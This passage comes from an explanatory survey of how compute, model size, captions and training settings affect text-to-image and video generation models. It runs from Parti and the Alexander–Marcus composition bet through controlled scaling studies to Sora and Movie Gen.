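| 20 billion | 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 7.23 |

The last step took almost seven times as much compute and improved FID by only 11%. People saw a bigger difference on PartiPrompts, a set of more than 1,600 prompts that the team wrote to cover harder requests. Five people judged each pair of pictures, and the majority thought the 20-billion-parameter model's picture matched the prompt better in 62.7% of cases and looked more realistic in 56.8%. The model's lead in matching the prompt was especially large for writing and symbols, unusual perspectives and imaginary scenes, but the two models did equally well on fruit, vegetables and plants.

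One prompt was for a kangaroo in front of the Sydney Opera House with a sign saying "Welcome Friends!" The largest model spelled the sign correctly, although nobody had prepared training data to teach spelling. The 3-billion-parameter model did not spell it correctly. Only the largest model drew a recognisable Porsche 356, while the next largest drew a clean-looking sports car that didn't match any real one.

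The largest Parti model, with 57 times the parameters of the smallest, was better at composition but still made every kind of compositional error. It could reliably draw up to seven objects of one kind, but when it was asked for ten red apples, only one of its eight top-ranked pictures had ten, and the others had between six and eleven. Whether it placed objects correctly on the left or right was usually a matter of chance, colours spread from one object to another, and even short phrases often had a few wrong letters. All of these errors became more common as prompts grew more complex.

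### The bet

In June 2022, the month Google announced Parti, the blogger Scott Alexander publicly guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most such errors within months. He had tried to design stained-glass windows with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which kept mixing up the parts of his descriptions. A commenter called Vitor disagreed, arguing that DALL-E 2 made these errors because it lacked an internal model of the world, and that a real solution might require human-level AI.

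Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, defended the forecast by pointing to language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had published simple questions that GPT-2 got wrong, and an advanced version of GPT-3 answered between five and seven of nine correctly. It also scored 4.5 out of 6 on questions that the original GPT-3 had got wrong. Alexander expected image models to improve in the same way, with a DALL-E 3 that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" solving the problems of DALL-E 2. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (Marcus, 2022), Marcus passed on an objection from his collaborator Ernest Davis that Alexander had retested only questions the older models failed, so he could not have noticed any that they had answered correctly and the newer model got wrong.

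Alexander and Vitor agreed on five scenes:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, as an oil painting
- a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail, as digital art
- an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick, as a 3D render
- a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball, as pixel art

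On 1 June 2025, they would give these prompts to the best available image model and generate ten pictures for each. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle disputes.

Ten attempts per prompt make this an easy test. A model that draws a scene correctly 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If it had the same 10% success rate on all five prompts, it would pass the test 77% of the time.

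### An early claim and the final result

Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022). A Google employee had run the prompts on Imagen and Parti, two unreleased Google models, replacing people with robots because Imagen would not generate images of humans. By Alexander's count, Imagen got three prompts right and Parti two, while DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion got none. He called this "some evidence" that scaling and normal progress were enough to improve composition.

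The comparison between Google's two models, Imagen and Parti, did little to support an explanation based on size. Imagen's image networks had 3 billion parameters in total, and its text encoder, the language model that turns a prompt into numbers for the image networks, had another 4.6 billion. Together, they had well under half of Parti's 20 billion.

Readers thought the grading was too generous. Staff at Surge AI, a data-labelling company, checked the Imagen pictures and accepted only the one of the cat. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim.

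In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus (2022) argued that five prompts were too few, that counting the best of ten pictures inflated the models' scores, and that trying several models raised the odds of a lucky result. He preferred Winoground, a test with 1,600 items in which a model must match two pictures to two captions that contain the same words in a different order. None of the models its creators tested did much better than chance, while people scored about 90%. Alexander accepted that five examples justified only limited confidence but maintained that they were "some evidence".

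The table follows the best results that Alexander later collected in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025).

| Date | Model | Prompts correct | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander; Gwern confirmed the win |

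Some of these grades are debatable. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Imagen 3 four out of five. The last result is much clearer, because GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. A model with a 10% chance of drawing each scene correctly would do that about once in 100,000 attempts, so the generous rule about ten pictures didn't affect the outcome.

### Marcus's argument and Alexander's answer

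Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but disputed what it proved. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), reconstructed the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Alexander bet that AI would do well on certain prompts.
2. Those prompts have something to do with composition.
3. AI now does well on them.
4. Therefore AI has mastered composition.

Marcus accepted the first three steps but rejected the fourth, because success on a few cases does not establish a general ability. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have ended up in training data, or developers could have made extra examples to fix these failures. He also argued that different mechanisms can produce the same picture, so a few successes are weak evidence of how a model works. He then asked GPT-4o for five figures on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed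 bear, and it failed four times in a row. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limitations inherent in large language models.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Marcus found that GPT-4o could draw a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which was not one of the prompts in the bet. The prompt that failed also tests more than composition, because it requires bodies that rarely appear in pictures. Yu and colleagues had seen the same difficulty with a much shorter prompt. Parti usually drew an astronaut on a horse even when they asked for a horse on an astronaut.

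Alexander had already answered Marcus's deeper objection, that models lacked a world model and more data would not supply one, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022). He replied that a world model may be a deeper form of pattern-matching, which networks develop as they grow. He gave Marcus's language questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. He argued that the child made similar mistakes despite having every part of the brain that adults have. He was close to 50% confident in this view.

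Alexander also expected new failures, and he reported one in the post declaring that he had won the bet. GPT-4o could not quite draw a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven holding a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and thought that models able to plan a picture and check it in stages would solve the problem.

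The two therefore agreed that complicated prompts would keep failing for a while, but disagreed about whether this reveals a permanent limit. Failures on long prompts alone cannot show which view is right. If a model gets each detail right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will draw 86% of scenes with three details correctly but only 60% of scenes with ten. Testing successive models on new prompts of increasing length would be more informative, because it would show whether the length they can handle keeps growing.

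### Was it size?

Alexander's forecast was right, but the bet did not test his explanation. GPT-4o is a language model that also generates images, while DALL-E 2 was a diffusion model guided by CLIP. OpenAI had also switched to detailed machine-written training captions with DALL-E 3, a change that markedly improved how well pictures followed prompts. OpenAI has never published GPT-4o's size or training compute, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the improvement came from scale.

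Experiments that change one component at a time give a better idea of how much each one matters. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia and colleagues, 2022) enlarged Imagen's text encoder and image network separately. Both changes helped, but enlarging the encoder helped far more. The paper also compared its largest encoder, the language model T5-XXL, with CLIP's text encoder. The two gave similar automatic scores on everyday captions, but on DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts that includes counting, positions and written text, people preferred the pictures made with T5-XXL in all 11 categories.

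Imagen's developers used an already trained language model as its encoder and left it unchanged. A 6ND estimate for the image networks therefore excludes the compute that trained the encoder, even though that compute improved the pictures. In this sense, Alexander's first guess, that a better language model would solve the problem, fits the Imagen result better than his later emphasis on a bigger image model.

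Newer evidence on encoders is mixed. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports that, in models that had not finished training, scores on the GenEval composition test rose steadily as the encoder grew from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters. But *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) found that three diffusion transformers, including Stable Diffusion 3, make little use of the encoder's information about a sentence as a whole.

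They replaced the encoder's output for each word with an average of its outputs for the same word in the same position in unrelated sentences. For "red" in "a red cube", they averaged over other sentences with "red" as the second word. This removes any sign that "red" describes the cube, but the models still produced images about as good as with the full output, even for prompts about counting and position. The image network must therefore determine which words belong together without that information from the encoder.

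Both sets of results can be right. Imagen used an older, largely convolutional image network, and a diffusion transformer may do some of the work that Imagen's encoder did. Spingarn and colleagues also changed the encoder's output only after training, so a larger encoder could still help a model learn. Their finding makes it more plausible that putting more compute into the image network improves composition, as the Parti comparison suggests.

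In *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained the same diffusion model with the same images and compute, changing only the captions. Longer descriptions in ordinary prose barely lowered the final loss, but it fell steadily when captions listed each object's attributes, position and relations to other objects in separate fields. They measured how informative a caption was by how much more probability a vision-language model assigned to it when given the image. Across 15 kinds of caption, the loss fell almost in a straight line as this measure rose. Developers can therefore improve an image model considerably without making it larger or training it for longer, although writing such captions also takes compute.

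### Composition, counting and text in 2026

Current models score near the maximum on older tests. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that the best GenEval score has risen from 0.61, when the test appeared in 2023, to about 0.90. The paper introduces 801 harder prompts, such as one for 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. To grade a picture, a vision model marks the relevant objects and a program then counts or measures them. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which a picture met every requirement.

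| Model | Text | Quantity and precision | Space and 3D | All nine areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 11.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 10.1 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 6.0 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 20.8 | 5.2 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 30.4 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 14.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 41.5 | 17.1 | 11.2 | 23.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (drawing with code) | 65.4 | 40.8 | 26.7 | 40.5 |

GPT-Image-1 is the version of GPT-4o's image generator that OpenAI offers to developers. That generator passed all five of Alexander's prompts but fails about 95% of these prompts. OpenAI's scores have almost tripled since that model. Google's Nano Banana Pro is the best of the ordinary image generators, but GPT-6 Astra beats it by writing a web page whose code draws the scene. A simple loop can place exactly 23 dice, though pictures drawn with code are less attractive.

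Hu and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the prompts before they went to GPT-Image-2.5. The overall score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 with no change to the image model. On tasks that require a calculation before drawing, the score rose from 6.5 to 55.8, which supports Alexander's idea that planning would help. On spatial tasks, it fell from 18.4 to 12.5. Rewriting the prompts with a smaller, 32-billion-parameter model barely changed the overall score.

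Larger image models do not always score higher on these prompts. The 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of the open model FLUX.2 klein both scored 2.9.

Spelling has improved even in fairly small models. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) compares systems on LongText-Bench, which tests whether a model can write long passages correctly inside a picture. LLaDA-Image, with 6 billion parameters, scored 92.3 out of 100 in English, and HiDream-O1-Image-Pro, with more than 200 billion, scored 98.2. In 2022, Parti needed 20 billion parameters to spell a two-word sign, so better data and methods now achieve much of what then required a larger model.

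## Video models: two controlled scaling studies

A five-second clip of 81 frames has 21 times as many tokens as a single image of the same size, even after the encoder has merged neighbouring frames. Choosing the wrong size for a video model therefore wastes a lot of compute. Two studies published in 2026, one from Adobe and one from the car-parts maker Valeo, measured how loss depends on model size, data and compute. Both had to deal with the fact that video models are very sensitive to their training settings, which an earlier study had shown.

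### Early laws for video

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*, trained models with 17 to 260 million parameters on clips of 17 frames at 256×256 pixels. They focused on the learning rate and the batch size. A larger batch makes the direction of each update more reliable but allows fewer updates for the same amount of data, so an intermediate size works best. In their fits, the best batch size is about six times larger with ten times more data, and the best learning rate is about 30% lower for a model ten times larger.

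These settings changed the estimated best model size for a given amount of training compute, C. When Yin and colleagues tuned them for every model, the best size grew as C^0.41 or C^0.43, depending on the fitting method. When they used one learning rate and one batch size throughout, it grew as C^0.52. At 10²² FLOP, the fixed settings give a best size of about 4 billion parameters, while tuned settings give 2.4 billion with a similar loss.

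The tuned law predicted the loss of larger runs well, to within 0.03% for a model with 1.07 billion parameters and 0.15% for one with 720 million parameters and 140 billion training tokens. The second model was close to the predicted best size and had about 195 tokens per parameter, similar to the 200 that the Abra study later found for images. But the law is based on small experiments. Chickering and colleagues note that the fitted models had no more than about 250 million parameters, and the budgets for finding the best size went no higher than 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

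Tencent used similar scaling laws to choose the size of a video model it released. *HunyuanVideo* (2024) describes seven image models with 92 million to 6.6 billion parameters, for which the best size grew with compute as C^0.56. The team then continued training the best image models on video, and the exponent dropped to 0.36. After considering the cost of running the model as well, they chose 13 billion parameters. By their formulas, that size is best for about 6 × 10²² FLOP of image training followed by 7 × 10²² FLOP of video training. Both figures cover only the first, low-resolution stage.

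### Carrying settings from a small model to a large one

*Chimera*, an Adobe study by Ge, Jiang and colleagues (2026), aimed to remove tuning as a source of error. If the learning rate suits the small models but not the large ones, a scaling curve mixes the effect of size with the effect of bad tuning.

Wide networks need smaller learning rates because each output of a layer is a sum over many inputs. Training tends to move the weights in a coordinated way, so the same change to each weight shifts the output further in a wider layer. The μP rules that Luma used for Abra correct for this. Chimera's parts do not all widen at the same rate, so it needed an extended version, which Ge and colleagues call HeteroP. The procedure works roughly as follows.

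1. Tune a small network. Theirs had 22 million active parameters, a width of 512 and four layers, and its best learning rate was 0.001.
2. For each weight matrix in the larger network, divide its number of inputs by the number in the small network. Call the result m.
3. Divide that matrix's learning rate by m, and divide the variance of its random starting values by m too.
4. Divide the contribution of each layer by the ratio of the two networks' depths.

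In a 32-layer network with a width of 2,048, most matrices have m = 4, so their learning rate falls to 0.00025, and each layer's contribution is divided by 8. Matrices whose inputs stay the same size as the network grows keep the original learning rate, which a single correction for the whole network would have wrongly reduced.

Ge and colleagues tested these rules on networks of different widths, with 20 million to 1.12 billion active parameters, and on networks of different depths, with 4 to 32 layers. The best base learning rate stayed close to 0.001 throughout. Without the rules, the best rate varied sixfold across the widths, and several runs with high rates became unstable.

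They also repeated their image study without the rules, using one learning rate for every size. The exponent for the best model size rose from about 0.48–0.51 to 0.58–0.59. Extrapolating the distorted law over a thousandfold increase in compute would lead to a model about twice as large as it should be. Fixed settings had biased the results of Yin and colleagues in the same direction. The distorted exponent is also close to the 0.57 that Liang and colleagues found for images with a single learning rate, which makes it more likely that poor tuning explains their disagreement with Abra.

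### Dividing a video budget

Ge and colleagues completed 36 usable image runs at 256×256 pixels and 30 video runs at 180p (180 pixels high). They trained all the video models from scratch, and no run repeated any data. They estimated the exponent for model size in three ways: from the lowest loss reached at each compute budget, from the best model size at each of several fixed budgets, and from a formula like the one Hoffmann and colleagues used for text.

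| Method | Exponent for images | Exponent for video |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss at each budget | 0.505 | 0.564 |
| Best size at fixed budgets | 0.481 | 0.555 |
| Fitted loss formula | 0.516 | 0.544 |

Ge and colleagues summarise these as 0.48 to 0.52 for images and 0.53 to 0.56 for video. Ten times more compute therefore calls for an image model 3.0 to 3.3 times larger, with a similar increase in data, or a video model about 3.5 to 3.7 times larger, with 2.7 to 2.9 times more data. Ge and colleagues suggest that video needs the larger increase in model size because the model must also learn how objects and cameras move, and which parts of one frame correspond to which parts of the next.

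The difference between the media is uncertain. The three methods use the same runs, so they could all be wrong in the same way. When Ge and colleagues refitted the video formula many times on random subsets of the models, 80% of the exponents fell between 0.47 and 0.80. That range includes 0.5, the exponent at which model size and data grow at the same rate.

The fitted formula for video is

L = 0.124 + 8.07/N^0.330 + 145.2/D^0.394

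where N counts active parameters. Minimising it for a budget of 10²¹ FLOP gives about 1.5 billion active parameters and 78 tokens per parameter. The image formula gives almost the same ratio. That is about four times the usual figure for text and less than half of Abra's, though Chimera is a mixture-of-experts model with roughly five times as many parameters in total as it uses for each token. On the video formula, going from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP removes about a third of the reducible loss but lowers the total only from 0.145 to 0.138.

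Studies of video thus disagree on whether model size should grow faster or slower than data. At 10²² FLOP, Chimera's formula gives a model with about 5 billion active parameters, twice the size that Yin and colleagues' tuned law gives. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the two laws give about 63 billion and 18 billion, respectively. Tencent's team and Yin and colleagues both started from pretrained image models, which may explain part of the gap. A network already trained on images may gain more from additional video than from additional parameters, but nobody has tested this by training the same video models with and without image pretraining. The laws also come from studies with different budgets and network designs.

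Most developers train on images and video together, so they have to choose how to mix them. At budgets between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, Ge and colleagues tried between one and five images per video clip. Image loss was lowest with about four images per clip at the smallest budget and three at the largest. Video loss was always lowest with one image per clip, the largest share of video they tried, so a larger share might have lowered it further. Near the best mixture for images, model size mattered far more than the ratio of images to clips.

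### Where Chimera's efficiency came from

Ge and colleagues also compared Chimera with the design of Wan 2.1, a widely used open video model from Alibaba. They trained a 2-billion-parameter version of each on the same data with the same objective, then added Chimera's features one at a time. The table shows how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 0.149.

| Version | Compute needed | Gain over Wan 2.1 design |
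|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 design | 4.29 × 10²⁰ FLOP | – |
| Chimera without the features below | 2.55 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.7 times |
| + mixture of experts | 1.76 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.4 times |
| + parallel streams between layers | 1.50 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.9 times |
| + transferred settings (HeteroP) | 0.63 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 6.8 times |

The 1.7-fold gain comes from the basic design. Three-quarters of Chimera's attention layers use an operation that needs less compute than ordinary attention. Its compute per token stays the same as the sequence gets longer, unlike that of ordinary attention. In their summary, Ge and colleagues report a 7.3-fold gain for the complete system, but their detailed figures work out at 6.8.

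Better settings gave the largest single gain, a factor of 2.4. This gain has little to do with Chimera's design, since μP already works for ordinary diffusion transformers and might have helped the Wan design too. The mixture of experts saved only about a third of the compute, which Ge and colleagues say is much less than language models usually gain from it.

Chimera's design, which changes how the network handles position and attention, also let it generate 30-second clips after training only on five-second ones. Ge and colleagues scored the last five seconds of each 30-second clip. Chimera's FID was only 6.5% worse than for five-second clips, compared with 50.5% worse for Wan 2.1 and 53.6% worse for HunyuanVideo-1.5. The other two models were not built for the resolution and frame rate used, so the comparison may favor Chimera.

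### Longer training or a larger model

Driving video is expensive to collect and subject to privacy law, so developers cannot simply gather more from the web. In *How Far Can 5.500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, Besnier, Cao and colleagues at Valeo (2026) used a fixed collection of front-camera footage from 28 countries. They cut it into 2.5-second clips, about 6.3 million of them for training, and trained diffusion models to continue a clip from its first frame.

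The study included more than 200 runs with 11 model sizes, from 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters. The researchers tried several learning rates and batch sizes at each size and kept the best result, instead of transferring settings from a small model. After 10 million training clips, counting repeats, the loss fell steadily with model size, from 0.1528 for the smallest model to 0.0828 for the largest, with no sign of levelling off.

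Besnier and colleagues stress that loss falls much faster with longer training than with model size, with exponents of about 0.74 for training and 0.21 for size. These exponents are easy to misread because each describes how quickly the loss approaches a limit, and the limits differ. Longer training brings a model closer to the lowest loss it can reach at its size. For the model with 1.1 billion parameters, that limit is about 0.078, so after 10 million clips its loss could fall by only another 0.005.

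According to their fitted formulas, doubling this model's training from 1 million to 2 million clips lowers the loss by about 0.010, but doubling it from 10 million to 20 million lowers it by only 0.002. At 10 million clips, doubling the number of parameters instead would lower the loss by about 0.003 for roughly the same extra compute. Longer training is the better choice early on, but a larger model becomes better as training continues, which is why Besnier and colleagues still recommend larger models for larger budgets.

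### Forecasting a model eight times larger

To forecast a model with 9 billion parameters, Besnier and colleagues took the lowest loss at each compute budget and fitted the formula

L = 0.0522 + 0.5955 · C^(−0.1544)

where C is in units of 10¹² FLOP. They planned to train the model on 10 million clips, which would take 1.438 × 10²¹ FLOP. The forecast then works as follows.

1. In the formula's units, C = 1.438 × 10⁹.
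2. C^(−0.1544) is about 0.0385.
3. Multiplying by 0.5955 gives a reducible loss of 0.0229.
4. Adding the irreducible loss of 0.0522 gives a total of 0.0751.

Besnier and colleagues give 0.0753, and rounding could explain the small difference. With ten times more compute, the reducible part would shrink by 30% to 0.0161, and the total would be about 0.068.

The finished model reached a loss of 0.0781. Besnier and colleagues describe this as an error of 3.6%, which is accurate but generous, because it compares the error with the whole loss rather than with the predicted improvement. The 1.1-billion-parameter model had already reached 0.0828, and the larger model was forecast to improve on that by 0.0075. It improved by 0.0047, more than a third less than forecast. The model had also trained on 12 million clips instead of the planned 10 million, and for that budget the formula gives an even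 lower loss, about 0.0745.

Besnier and colleagues think the learning rate explains the gap. Training became unstable at this size, so they cut the rate to a tenth of its original value after 3.2 million clips. The models used to fit the law had kept a constant rate after a short warm-up. The explanation is plausible because video models are sensitive to such settings. Another possibility is that the law bends somewhere between 1.1 and 9 billion parameters, but the team trained no models in between to test this.

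They also fitted a curve to the large model's loss during training, and the curve approaches 0.0748. They count this as independent support for the forecast of 0.0753, but the support is weak because the forecast was for 10 million clips and 0.0748 is the limit after endless training. According to the same curve, the model would need about 160 million clips to reach 0.0753.

Even so, the larger model was clearly better. With 12 million clips of training, it reached about the loss that the 1.1-billion-parameter model only approached after more than ten times as much additional training.

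### What the larger driving models could do

Besnier and colleagues then compared generated clips with real ones. They calculated FID with features from two image networks, Inception and DINOv2, and FVD with features from two video networks, I3D and VideoMAE. Lower scores are better in every column.

| Parameters | FID, Inception | FID, DINOv2 | FVD, I3D | FVD, VideoMAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 26.9 | 280.2 | 176.0 | 198.4 |
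| 135 million | 10.7 | 132.5 | 68.4 | 116.9 |
| 447 million | 8.7 | 117.8 | 48.1 | 99.4 |
| 1.1 billion | 5.6 | 87.1 | 33.9 | 89.5 |
| 9 billion | 4.9 | 60.8 | 37.2 | 75.9 |

The largest model was best on every measure except FVD with I3D features, where it did about 9% worse than the model with 1.1 billion parameters. Each size was scored once, on one set of 2,000 test videos, so this difference may be due to chance. The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the measure. Going from 1.1 to 9 billion parameters improved FID by 12% with Inception features and by 30% with DINOv2 features.

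Besnier and colleagues fine-tuned both models to follow a given route for the car, with extra weight on rare manoeuvres, and this changed the scores as much as model size did. The fine-tuned 1.1-billion-parameter model had a better FID with Inception features (4.4) than the 9-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning. The comparison is uneven because a model that receives the route has less to predict. When both models were fine-tuned, the 9-billion-parameter model was better on all four measures, including FVD with I3D features (24.7 against 32.9).

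Both models also beat earlier systems on nuScenes, a public collection of driving video, after fine-tuning on it. The larger one scored an FID of 2.7 and an FVD of 25.5, compared with 6.9 and 89.4 for Vista, an earlier driving model. The 1.1-billion-parameter model already had most of that lead, with scores of 3.1 and 28.5. The larger model was slightly worse than the smaller one on FVD with VideoMAE features, and Besnier and colleagues again suspect its lower learning rate.

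The clearest visible difference was how long a scene held together. Besnier and colleagues show one difficult example, a car turning left, continued for five seconds, twice the length of the training clips:

- Models with fewer than 20 million parameters drew a plausible street but soon lost track of the objects in it.
- The 135-million-parameter model correctly continued the turn but could not keep the motion coherent.
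- The 1.1-billion-parameter model looked better but broke down after about 2.5 seconds.
- The 9-billion-parameter model stayed coherent for all five seconds.

One scene is not enough to establish a rule about size and duration, but it shows an improvement that the small change in loss would not suggest.

### When a lower loss misleads

*Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (Guo, Wu et al., 2026) tested whether video models with a lower loss are also better at a particular task, using a simulated 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube. The models received a picture of the solved cube and a list of nine turns, and had to generate a video of the turns from a fixed view of three faces. The turns determine the correct colours, so the researchers could check every sticker.

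The autoregressive diffusion models generated the video one compressed frame at a time. After 1.5 million training videos, one with 1 billion parameters had a lower loss than one with 70 million, but it coloured all the visible stickers correctly after only 3.7% of turns, compared with 41% for the smaller model. With more training, the larger model overtook the smaller one and eventually reached 83.7%. At any one size, lower loss generally went with higher accuracy, so the loss was a reasonable guide to a single model's progress but a poor way to compare models of different sizes.

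Driving models can generate good video without being very useful for driving. *Autonomous Driving through Video Generative Modeling* (2025), which covers an earlier autoregressive model from Valeo, reports that larger versions did better when researchers compared their planned routes with recorded drives. But neither larger models nor more data consistently improved safety when the system's own decisions affected what happened next. The newer Valeo study also measured loss on test drives similar to the training drives, so its results don't show how the models would handle unfamiliar physics.

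### Repeating the same footage

Valeo had only 5,500 hours of footage, so it had to train its models on many clips more than once. To measure the effect of this repetition, Besnier and colleagues reduced the amount of different footage used to train the 135-million-parameter model, while keeping the total number of training clips, counting repeats, at 12.5 million.

| Different footage | Approximate passes over it | Loss |
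|---|---|---|
| 5,500 hours | 2 | 0.0939 |
| 55 hours | 200 | 0.0980 |
| 5.5 hours | 2,000 | much higher |

Cutting the footage a hundredfold raised the loss by 0.0041. Besnier and colleagues call repetition up to this point harmless, which is a slight exaggeration, since their formula for model size predicts about the same increase from making the model 40% smaller. The increase is still small for such a large cut in footage.

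Their explanation is that a diffusion model never repeats exactly the same prediction task, because the noise is different each time it trains on a clip. An ordinary autoregressive model predicts the same next token from the same earlier tokens on every pass.

Experiments on text support this. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that repeated text was almost as useful as new text for about 4 passes in autoregressive models and up to 100 passes in diffusion models. Text diffusion models hide words instead of adding noise to pictures, but the principle is similar. A passage of L words has 2^L possible combinations of hidden words, while an autoregressive model trains on only L different beginnings of the passage.

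The driving test covers only the 135-million-parameter model. Larger models can memorise more, and Besnier and colleagues expect new footage to matter again when large models train for longer. Their 9-billion-parameter model made only about two passes over the data, so its result doesn't show whether they are right. Text models also provide some encouraging evidence. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained for 96 passes over the same billion tokens. Larger autoregressive models overfitted more, while larger diffusion models kept improving. If a large video model could also tolerate 200 passes, Valeo's footage would provide more than 1.2 billion training clips, about 100 times as many as the company's largest model has used.

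## Sora, Movie Gen and Grok Imagine: the largest video training runs

Valeo's largest driving model took less than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. Meta's Movie Gen took about a thousand times as much, and some other commercial video models may have taken more. Nobody trains a series of models at that scale to isolate the effect of compute, so most of the evidence comes from what each developer chose to publish about a single run. Meta published a detailed account of Movie Gen, OpenAI published some demonstrations of Sora, and xAI has published almost nothing about how it built Grok Imagine.

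### Sora at 1, 4 and 32 times the compute

OpenAI announced Sora in February 2024 as a model that could generate up to a minute of video. It is a diffusion transformer, and each of its tokens covers a small area of the picture for a short time. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) compares clips generated from the same prompt and the same random noise at a base level of training compute, 4 times that level and 32 times that level. OpenAI concluded that quality improves "markedly" with compute. The investment firm Factorial Funds argued in *Under The Hood*, its analysis of Sora, that this suggests the scaling recipe for language models should work for video too.

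The comparison supports only part of that argument. OpenAI described the clips as samples taken "as training progresses", so they probably come from one model at three points in its training, not from three models of different sizes. Any generator improves during the early part of its training. OpenAI gave no quality score and did not say how many FLOP the base level used, so nobody can tell whether another 32-fold increase would help as much.

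OpenAI also listed abilities that it called "purely phenomena of scale", meaning that nobody had designed the model specifically to have them:

- People and objects move consistently through three-dimensional space as the camera turns.
- A person or animal often stays the same after something hides it or it leaves the frame.
- Some actions have lasting effects, such as a painter's strokes staying on the canvas.
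- Given a prompt that mentions Minecraft, Sora can draw the game's world and control the player at the same time.

None of the published clips show a version of Sora with less training failing at these things, so readers have to take OpenAI's word that scale produced these abilities. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here*, the announcement of the next version, repeated the claim, attributing object permanence to more pre-training compute. But the original report also describes improvements with other causes. Sora framed its subjects better than a version trained on videos cropped to squares, and detailed machine-written captions improved video quality and how well the videos matched their prompts.

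Sora still got basic physics wrong. Glass did not shatter properly, food sometimes looked untouched after a bite, and objects appeared from nowhere in long clips. OpenAI had not published the model's size, training data or total compute when it closed the Sora product in April 2026.

### What went into Movie Gen

Meta disclosed much more about its model. *Movie Gen* (2024) describes a 30-billion-parameter flow-matching transformer that generates up to 16 seconds of video from a written prompt. Meta trained it on roughly a billion images and 100 million video clips, using up to 6,144 Nvidia H100 chips. A separate 7-billion-parameter model enlarges the video to full HD, and a 13-billion-parameter model adds sound.

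Training on video takes so much compute mainly because each clip contains so many tokens. Meta's autoencoder shrinks a video eightfold in height, width and time, and the transformer then groups the latents into 2×2 patches. A 256-frame clip at 768×768 pixels therefore becomes 48 × 48 × 32 = 73,728 tokens, compared with 256 tokens for a single 256×256 image.

Training started with small images because they take less compute. When Meta trained on images and video together from the start, the results were noticeably worse after the same amount of chip time. The table shows the three main stages. The 6ND figures come from *Compute-intensive models*, a database from the research group Epoch AI. The last column adds the compute for attention, calculated from the model's 48 layers and its width of 6,144.

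| Stage | Examples processed | Tokens per example | 6ND | With attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 256 pixels | 1.94 billion | 256 | 0.9 × 10²³ | 0.9 × 10²³ |
| Images and video, 256 pixels | 395 million | 8,192 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 6.8 × 10²³ |
| Images and video, 768 pixels | 74 million | 73,728 | 9.8 × 10²³ | 24 × 10²³ |
| Total | | | 1.65 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |

In the last stage, the forward pass takes about 4 × 48 × 73,728 × 6,144, or 8.7 × 10¹⁰, FLOP per token for attention and only 6 × 10¹⁰ for the parameters. The 6ND formula therefore leaves out about half of Movie Gen's training compute. The corrected total is slightly too high, because it is calculated as if every clip had 256 frames, and some had only 128 or 192.

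One high-resolution clip takes about 700 times as much compute as one small image. The last stage covered only 3% of the examples but took about three-quarters of the compute, so training on longer or sharper video can take much more compute even if the number of parameters and clips stays the same.

### Choosing Movie Gen's size with a language-model law

Movie Gen's transformer closely follows the design of Llama 3, Meta's language model, and the Movie Gen team tested whether it also followed Llama 3's scaling law. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta fitted that law by training language models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters at a range of fixed compute budgets. The Movie Gen team trained versions with 5, 9, 17 and 30 billion parameters at budgets from 10²² to 1.7 × 10²² FLOP and found the best size at each budget. The results were very close to the Llama 3 law,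 and the team concluded that language-model laws may be a reasonable guide for media models too. Tencent, by contrast, had fitted its own laws for HunyuanVideo.

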